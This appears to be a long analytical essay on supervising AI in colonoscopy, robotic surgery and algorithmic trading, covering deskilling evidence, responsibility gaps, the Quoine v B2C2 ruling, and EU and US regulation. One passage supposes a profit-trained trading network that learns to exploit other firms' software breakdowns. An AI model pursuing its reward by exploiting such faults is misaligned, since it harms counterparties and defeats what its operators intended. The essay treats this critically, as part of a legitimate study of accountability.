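van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about a study of the same name, describe automation bias as deferring to an AI suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency is a related problem, in which people look less carefully because a machine is looking too.

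Much of the recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera. Software can mark anything on the screen that looks like a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the same study, cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) that tracked where people looked. With the software on, participants' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance, and they mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that endoscopists wait for the marks instead of searching themselves. They may be right, but a shorter eye path doesn't by itself show that anyone missed a polyp.

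Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which performance got worse with a computer's help because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

Endoscopists seem to be aware of both problems. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system. Nearly 78% liked using the software, but half thought it gave too many false alerts, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

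It isn't clear how far this applies to finance. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings without reading them is an example, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often traders defer to software. The tasks also differ, because an endoscopist can look again at the same patch of bowel, while a trader never finds out what price a different order would have fetched.

### Whether working with AI erodes skill

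In the study that prompted the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether endoscopists get worse at working without AI once they are used to having it. Four centres in Poland introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, after which the examination date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

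The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous).

| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

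The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support.

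#### Objections to a causal reading

The patients in the two periods may have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other factors, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that their paper doesn't make clear whether every patient in the later group was randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The paper also doesn't report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried through the extra work, they would have found fewer adenomas even if the software hadn't affected their skills.

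The 25.3% rate with the software on is also puzzling, because it was lower than the rate before anyone had AI, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain why both later rates were lower. But a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would produce the same pattern, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

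Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas matter more for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Budzyń and colleagues also argue that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. That seems reasonable, but it also makes a real loss of skill in that time less likely. If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists had probably become less attentive rather than less able. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is genuine.

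#### Later evidence

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
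|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the periods before and after AI. For the experienced group, the result is compatible with odds of detection between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. That range excludes the Polish estimate of a 31% fall, but that estimate is uncertain enough that both results could be right. The trial is less informative about the less experienced group because its members were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last period.

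The two studies also differed in whether the endoscopists still used AI. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped, while the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if it is real, may disappear after endoscopists stop using AI.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, reported no decline either. They compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a single centre in Japan that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved when working without AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described this as reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

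A letter published in February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Endoscopists working without AI had found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests the software distracts people with trivial polyps. If so, these endoscopists kept their skill but used it badly when the AI was on. But distraction seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a cancer is usually easier to notice than a tiny polyp. The patients in the two groups may also have differed despite the matching.

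*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent. On balance, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, but the evidence that people pay less attention while working alongside AI is somewhat better.

### Trainees who never get the practice

Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who had decades of skill to lose, the surgical trainees Matt Beane studied were still learning. For *Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2018), he spent two years comparing robotic and open surgery at five sites, and interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. Trainees learned open surgery by gradually taking over more of the operation, but they had far less to do in robotic surgery. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that they get "ten to twenty times less practice", probably because a surgeon at a console controls several arms herself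 and no longer needs the trainee's hands.

Only a minority of trainees found an effective alternative, Beane writes in The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he says they took up robotic surgery while still in medical school, to the detriment of their general education, and spent hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings. They also found ways to struggle through live operations with little expert supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning because it involved bending or breaking the rules.

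The study is good evidence of how training worked in these hospitals, but it doesn't measure how well the trainees operated later. The surgeons teleoperated these robots, so learned policies didn't cause the trainees' lack of practice. A robot that did the sewing itself might leave trainees with even less practice and reduce senior surgeons' practice too. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen on a trading desk where nobody under forty has ever sold a large block of shares without an algorithm.

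### When the system is better than its supervisor

Some people conclude that supervision of a better-performing system is only nominal, because the supervisor either approves everything and makes no difference, or intervenes and makes the results worse. Dowding and Taylor give an economic reason to expect this. People delegate a task because they lack the time or expertise for it, and someone who could monitor the work perfectly might as well do it herself. Dowding and Taylor also cite an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) on detecting deceptive statements. The program was more accurate than people, and letting people overrule it made the final judgments less accurate.

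A supervisor can catch most of a system's mistakes and still increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. The supervisor catches 80 of the 100 mistakes, but she also overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, creating 198 new mistakes. The total rises from 100 to 218. To reduce the total, she would have to overrule fewer than about 0.8% of the correct decisions.

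However, this treats all mistakes as equally bad. If overruling a robot unnecessarily delays surgery by five minutes, and catching a mistake prevents a cut bile duct, then preventing 80 injuries is worth 198 delays. An unnecessary stop is riskier in trading, because it can leave a fund holding shares while the price falls.

A system that is better on average may still be worse in some cases. Dowding and Taylor also cite Hekler and colleagues (2019), who found that a neural network classified images of suspected skin cancer more accurately than dermatologists, but that combining the two was more accurate still. Combining them can help when people and machines make different mistakes. The supervisor may also have information the system lacks, such as how many shares a fund really owns.

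The claim is too strong as a general rule. It is most convincing when the supervisor has the same information as the system, less time to use it, and much to lose from each interruption. Someone watching a fast trading program may well be in that position, but a surgeon standing next to a slow robot usually isn't.

### Ways to make supervision work

#### Handing over the difficult cases

A system could handle routine cases alone and call a person for the rest. Cummings recommends a similar division, in which machines do well-rehearsed tasks for which they have reliable sensors and people deal with greater uncertainty. But the person would then see only difficult cases, often without preparation. Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. However, regularly handling difficult cases might be good practice. Cummings considers a pilot who has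 dealt with many failures more of an expert than one who has flown as many hours without any.

Handover also takes time. If a surgeon needs a minute to understand the situation, the robot has to be able to wait safely that long. It probably can with a half-finished row of stitches, but not with a bleeding artery. A surgeon took over successfully in the fourth rabbit, but that is only one case, and the surgeon was already there.

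#### Reporting uncertainty

A robot that signals when its uncertainty is high could direct the supervisor's attention to where it is needed. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend displays that show the software's uncertainty and what in the image led to each mark, but this remedy is untested.

False alarms would be a problem even if the reports were quite accurate. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and the robot flags 90% of the dangerous movements and 1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 movements, it flags nine dangerous ones and about 100 safe ones. Only about one warning in 12 is real, so a surgeon may start to ignore them. A robot may also report high confidence in a wrong decision when a situation is unlike any in its training.

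#### Practice and simulation

People can keep up their skills by practising. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it.

The endoscopists in the Polish study did nearly half of their later colonoscopies with the software off, so they had plenty of practice without AI. If the software caused the fall in detection, ordinary work without it wasn't enough to prevent it. Deliberate training with feedback might do better.

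Battaglia and colleagues found limited research showing some improvement in patients' results after simulation-based training. Beane described trainees who spent hundreds of hours on simulators and recordings but still needed live operations. Simulators also can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies, and thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence.

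#### Supervising limits instead of actions

People can't judge each action of a very fast system as it happens, but they can choose sensible limits in advance and let software enforce them. Suppose a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 100 shares at $40. It trades $4 million a second, so a trader who reacts in two seconds stops it after $8 million. A few lines of code can halt it at $1 million, after a quarter of a second, and the trader can then take as long as she needs to find out what happened.

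Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about industrial plants. She wrote that a failure that unfolds in only a few seconds requires a reliable automatic response. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built.

Some practical evidence supports using limits. For example, a safety program stopped the robot in the fourth rabbit, and hard blocks cancelled more than half of Citigroup's mistaken basket. But a limit only works if someone has thought of it and keeps it up to date.

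Someone who knows what a good sale looks like still has to review the results to catch a policy that sells slightly too cheaply within its limits. The firm may have trouble finding such a person if its traders have only ever watched algorithms.

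## Who is responsible for the outcome

Suppose patients in three operating rooms each have a knee replacement and come out with a cut ligament on the inner side of the joint, which leaves the knee unstable.

In the first case, the surgeon shapes the bone by hand and the saw slips. She controls the saw throughout, and every surgeon knows that a saw can slip near a ligament. She may not have been careless, since this happens to careful surgeons too, but she is clearly the person to ask about it.

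In the second case, a programmed mill cuts the bone to a plan, but a bug in the planning software has made the volume of bone to remove 4 mm too wide. The surgeon approves the plan and the mill follows it exactly. The programmer controlled the calculation and could have found the error by checking the code. The surgeon controlled whether the mill started, and could have foreseen the injury if the screen showed how close the planned cut came to the ligament.

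In the third case, a learned policy proposes to trim the inner edge of the bone, and the surgeon approves. The knee is scarred from an earlier operation, and the policy takes a path it never took in testing. It cuts the ligament before she can react. She controlled whether the step went ahead, but not the path the policy took. The engineers chose the training data, but they couldn't work out the path from the network's parameters. They could have foreseen that the policy would eventually injure someone, but not that it would injure this patient in this way.

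### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that cases like the third leave nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for what it does within the specification, and the manufacturer for any departure from it.
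3. Engineers can't read what a neural network has learned. If the machine goes on learning in use, its surroundings also shape its behaviour, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. So the manufacturer can't predict what the machine will do in a particular case, and no manual can tell the operator.
5. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it has more information than a person, works too fast, or operates where no expert is available.
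6. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down her house, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third premise, he imagines lifts that learn an office tower's traffic patterns and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own parameters since it sold them. Matthias thinks people won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so moral and legal rules have to account for the gap.

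A manufacturer might be unable to predict a machine's behaviour because the machine has changed since it left the factory or because nobody can read a neural network. The argument combines these two reasons, but only the second applies to a locked policy, whose manufacturer can test the exact version the surgeon will use. In the third operating room, nobody had tested the policy on scarred knees, a fault that somebody could have corrected.

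Matthias recognises that accidents without a responsible person are also not new. He describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society pays through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. But the patient with the cut ligament might object to the comparison, because somebody decided to use the robot on her.

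### Three replies

One reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. A hospital that buys a learning robot is in a similar position. Matthias partly accepts this in a note, saying that the manufacturer of the lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate point.

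Whether anyone is to blame for an injury seems to be a separate question from whether the hospital was right to use the robot. Suppose surgeons working by hand accidentally cut a ligament in three operations out of 1,000, and the robot cuts it in one. A hospital that switches to the robot prevents two injuries in every 1,000 operations and has done nothing wrong. It can explain its choice to the one patient the robot injures, and perhaps it should compensate her, but she still has nobody to blame. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap in responsibility look wider than it is. Even when nobody deserves blame, people can decide who pays compensation.

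Another reply is that people can divide responsibility in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners with systems that steer them away from other planes in a split second. Pilots normally leave such emergencies to the system, so a pilot may not be in control at the critical moment. But he has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do. Its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

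Responsibility for a knee surgery robot could be divided between its manufacturer and a named surgeon. The manufacturer would have to publish the kinds of knee on which it had tested the robot's policy, and the surgeon would have to compare each patient with that list. If the list excluded scarred knees and she used the robot on one anyway, she would be responsible for any resulting injury. If the list wrongly included scarred knees, the manufacturer would be responsible. This only works if people can carry out the duties assigned to them. A hospital rule that made the surgeon responsible for every movement of the robot would give her the blame without giving her any more control.

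The third reply is that control doesn't require prediction. Matthias rejects the idea that designers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, because a statistic doesn't guarantee that the machine won't make an error. That standard seems too strict. The surgeon in the first operating room can't predict when her hand will slip, and a portfolio manager can't predict every trade her staff will make. We still hold both responsible for how they handle a known risk. A person can control something unpredictable by limiting what it can do, watching it and keeping it out of situations it handles badly.

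### Meaningful human control

If control isn't prediction, it needs another definition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer one. They developed it for the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners were demanding "meaningful human control" without explaining in detail what it meant. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, since somebody who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They also doubt that a person always has to make a decision just before the machine acts.

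Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. They count the machine as part of this process, and derive two conditions that a system must meet.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Checking this means asking what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It was right about most pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a surgical policy might avoid the ligament only because pale fat lay next to it in the training images. It would pass many tests, but fail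 in a scarred knee where the fat was missing.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. She must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

| Cause of the injury | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
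| Saw slips in the surgeon's hand | Met, since she would have cut elsewhere if the ligament had been elsewhere | Met by the surgeon |
| Mill follows a wrong plan | Met only if people check the plan and protect the ligament | Met if the surgeon knows that the mill cuts everything inside the volume |
| Learned policy takes a bad path | Probably not met in scarred knees | Met only if someone knew the policy's limits and accepted responsibility for them |

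The mill itself can't detect a ligament, so it can't respond to the surgeon's wish to spare one. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to people and machines together, and they allow people to meet the tracking condition by changing the surroundings. For example, a city could keep self-driving cars in separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. Surgeons do something similar when they move soft tissue out of the mill's way.

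We can see from the learned policy why one person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer knows that the training data contained no scarred knees, but assumes that surgeons are responsible for choosing patients. The surgeon accepts that responsibility, but thinks the robot can handle scarring. Each of them meets only one part of the condition, and neither prevents the injury. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and call it a responsibility gap. Unlike Matthias's gap, people can close this one by training the surgeon or telling her about the missing data.

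A trading network can fail the tracking condition without making any obvious mistake. The network that learned to sell 60% of an order in the morning would still do so on a day when the portfolio manager expected bad news at noon, even though her reasons had changed.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count when those of the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer conflict. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while its user does something wrong with it. The tracing condition could stop being met without anyone noticing, because a surgeon who understood a policy's limits may no longer understand them after the manufacturer retrains it. The two conditions are more useful for designing a system, or deciding whether to buy it, than for settling a dispute after an injury.

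### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people may be quick to blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's evidence comes mainly from two accidents and the news coverage of them. In 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the tank they inferred it from stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that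 set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

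The operators and pilots in these accidents did make serious mistakes, so the blame was partly justified. Elish argues that it was out of proportion to their control. That is a matter of judgement, although the misleading instruments support it. Two well-known accidents can't show how often people are blamed disproportionately. Elish discusses only public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and doesn't examine legal liability.

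Elish also gives a counterexample from medicine. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed a wrong series of commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician repeated it. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. She suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and partly because they had no way to see that anything was wrong.

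This makes the surgeon in the third operating room easy to blame. She was present, the injury was visible at once, and the robot's log records that she approved the step, but not what she hadn't been told about the training data. Elish finds a similar problem in the rules for certifying autopilots. Under those rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gave the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only he can be at fault. A robot's manual that told the surgeon to watch every movement and stop any dangerous one would shift blame to her in much the same way.

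Trading offers some evidence against a general rule that blame falls only on the person closest to the error. The regulators who investigated Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022 described the trader's errors but also faulted the firm's controls. Regulators who investigate for two years may be less likely than headline writers to blame only the nearest person.

### Whose state of mind counts

Blame often depends on what someone knew or intended, which is difficult to establish when two programs deal with each other. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) addressed this for programs with hand-written rules. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used it. The dispute arose from a chain of errors in April 2017:

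1. Quoine had its own program that copied prices from other exchanges and placed most of the standing offers on Quoine's exchange. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost its price data and stopped placing new orders.
2. Over the next six days, the order book emptied. The exchange's software then wrongly concluded that two customers might not be able to repay ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them with bitcoin at the best price available.
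3. The offers it found came from B2C2's program, which had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders to calculate from. The normal price was about 0.04.
4. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the normal price, it would have received about 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known this. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place. At the trial, Quoine suggested treating the programs as the parties' legal agents. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2019), the judge refused because the programs only did what people had programmed them to do.

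A majority of the appeal judges looked instead at the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, who had written almost all of B2C2's program. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he set the fallback price, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

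One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought it would have been obvious to any human that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 did send Quoine a message about a "major Quoine database breakdown" at 6:15 the next morning, as soon as a person saw the trades.

#### Applying the case to a learned program

The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, which the court defined as always producing the same output from the same input. It added that such a program does only what people programmed it to do and can't develop its own responses. Both descriptions are true of a hand-written program, but only the first is true of a locked neural network. Nobody chose the network's outputs, so examining the programmer's reasons for them would be pointless.

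Suppose B2C2 had trained a network to maximise profit. Training might have led it to leave absurd offers in an empty market, which are profitable because another firm's software occasionally breaks down and accepts them. The network would then be exploiting mistakes, although no engineer had intended this or even thought of it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose state of mind matters when a party contracts through an AI system that isn't deterministic. The ruling doesn't settle that question, which is nearly as hard for a locked network.

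If nobody were responsible for what a trained program does, a firm could avoid this part of contract law by training its programs instead of writing them. The majority quoted two commentators who said that such immunity for everyone who trades by algorithm "cannot be correct".

A court could ask whether the people who chose the reward and the training data should have realised that the network would learn to profit from breakdowns. That might be hard to prove. A more promising approach follows from the majority's holding that a court should consider anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned up to the moment of the contract. If B2C2's staff had noticed that their network made much of its profit from other firms' faults and had left it running, a court could hold that knowledge against B2C2. This gives firms a reason not to study what their networks have learned, but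 a limited one, because wilful blindness counts as knowledge under Singapore law.

Another option is to follow Mance and ask what a person would have realised on seeing the trade. This test works equally well for written and learned programs because it doesn't depend on how they were made. But traders would be less certain that a completed trade will stand. The majority objected that both sides had agreed to trade without a final human check, so judges shouldn't add one afterwards.

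In a 2018 patent case quoted in SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020), the UK Supreme Court remarked that courts know how to identify the "governing mind" of a company and would no doubt be able to do the same for robots. SCL noted that no UK court had yet had to do so. The comparison with companies isn't very reassuring, because a neural network has only parameters, not directors and employees whose knowledge a court can examine.

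### The surgeon's negligence and the manufacturer's liability

Compensation for a physical injury depends less on anyone's intentions. In most countries, a patient who sues a surgeon for negligence has to prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this caused the injury. The patient may also sue the hospital, either as the surgeon's employer or for its own failings, such as poor training on the robot. A few countries, including New Zealand and Sweden, compensate many injured patients without requiring proof of negligence.

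A manufacturer is usually strictly liable for a defective product, so the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. In the European Union, a 1985 directive sets the rules, and the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will replace it for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

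| Cause of the injury | Surgeon's negligence | Manufacturer's liability under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Saw slips in the surgeon's hand | Only if a competent surgeon would have avoided the slip | None, unless the saw was defective |
| Mill follows a wrong plan | Only if she should have noticed the error | Likely, because the planning software was defective |
| Learned policy takes a bad path | Only if a competent surgeon would not have approved the step or used the robot on this knee | Possible, if the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect |

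The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or over a network. This makes clear that the mill's manufacturer can be liable for a fault in the planning software even if the steel and motors are sound.

The directive also requires judges deciding whether a product is defective to consider how its ability to learn after release affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is almost the opposite of the defence Matthias imagined for the lift manufacturer.

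Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. Under the new directive, they can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. So a manufacturer that retrains a policy and introduces a new fault can't avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

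A patient would find it very hard to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused her injury. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

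Even with this help, the third case remains uncertain. A robot that cuts the ligament in one operation out of 1,000 might be as safe as people are entitled to expect, especially if surgeons cut it three times as often. The patient's lawyer would probably argue that the robot's record should be judged on scarred knees like the patient's. If the robot injures one scarred knee in 20 and the manufacturer never tested it on any, the average over all knees is a weak defence.

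A manufacturer may also be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge when it released the product. Countries can exclude this defence for some products. The defence would be weak in the case of the scarred knee, because the manufacturer could have discovered the fault by running an obvious test.

Some of these rules work against a moral crumple zone, though they don't prevent colleagues or newspapers from blaming a surgeon. If a defect and a surgeon's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the surgeon or the hospital. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. An instruction in the manual to stop the robot within 0.04 seconds would therefore give the manufacturer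 little protection.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, the directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another. If a country missed the deadline, a patient there would have to rely on the older national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. A robot sold before the deadline stays under the old rules, unless a later update or continued learning changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

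The directive offers little help to the pension fund whose learned execution algorithm sells slightly too cheaply. It covers individuals for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use for work, but not for purely financial losses. The fund would first have to notice the loss, and then either rely on its contract with the software supplier, which may well limit the supplier's liability, or prove that someone was negligent.

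## How surgery and trading are overseen

A pension fund can sue only after it has lost money and noticed the loss. Regulators also try to prevent harm, and their rules take five forms: approval before use, control of later changes, hard limits on what a system can do, live intervention by a person, and records for later review. Both sectors use all five to some extent. Surgery relies mainly on approval of the device and on a named surgeon who is responsible for the operation. In trading, hardly anyone outside the firm examines an algorithm before it trades, but its orders must stay within numerical limits, which are the same whether the orders come from a person, a fixed schedule or a neural network.

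### Approval before use

In the US, the FDA treats all surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. Lee and colleagues trace this practice to AESOP, a camera-positioning robot the agency cleared in 1993. Of the 49 robots in their review, 44 took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The maker can usually do this with laboratory tests instead of a trial on patients. The other five took the De Novo route, for new kinds of device that have no predicate. A device accepted through De Novo can then serve as the predicate for later ones.

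The weakness of 510(k) is predicate creep. Each robot resembles the one before it, but the last in a long chain may be very different from the first. If the tests can't detect a failure rate 10% higher than the predicate's, the rate could nearly double over seven clearances (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without any single comparison revealing a problem.

A learned policy would make the comparison harder still. Lee and colleagues ask whether a robot without machine learning is a safe predicate for one that has it. Even if two robots had identical arms and equally accurate motors, the FDA could infer very little from that about how a learned policy behaves on scarred tissue.

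The FDA has been able to accept level 2 and level 3 robots partly because the surgeon reviews what the robot is about to do and makes the final decision. The FDA approves devices, while state boards license surgeons and each hospital decides who may use which robot. Lee and colleagues mention a concern that a robot at level 4 or 5 would in effect be practising medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

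In the EU, the maker of a surgical robot normally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI systems in devices that need such a check. The maker will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The date for devices is a year later than the one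 in the original law.

The AI Act may never apply fully to surgical robots. The July amendment lets the European Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules on medical devices. The proposal, as quoted by the European doctors' organisation CPME (2026), would also move medical devices from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B, where the high-risk duties take effect only through further legislation for each sector. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. If the proposal becomes law before August 2028, the duty of human oversight may apply to surgeons only through later rules on devices, or not at all.

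Trading has no equivalent of device clearance in the US or the EU. A US exchange does need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to offer a new type of order, and the SEC has approved one from Nasdaq that is based on reinforcement learning. But a broker or fund that writes or trains its own algorithm approves it internally. White & Case doesn't list trading among the areas for stand-alone high-risk AI.

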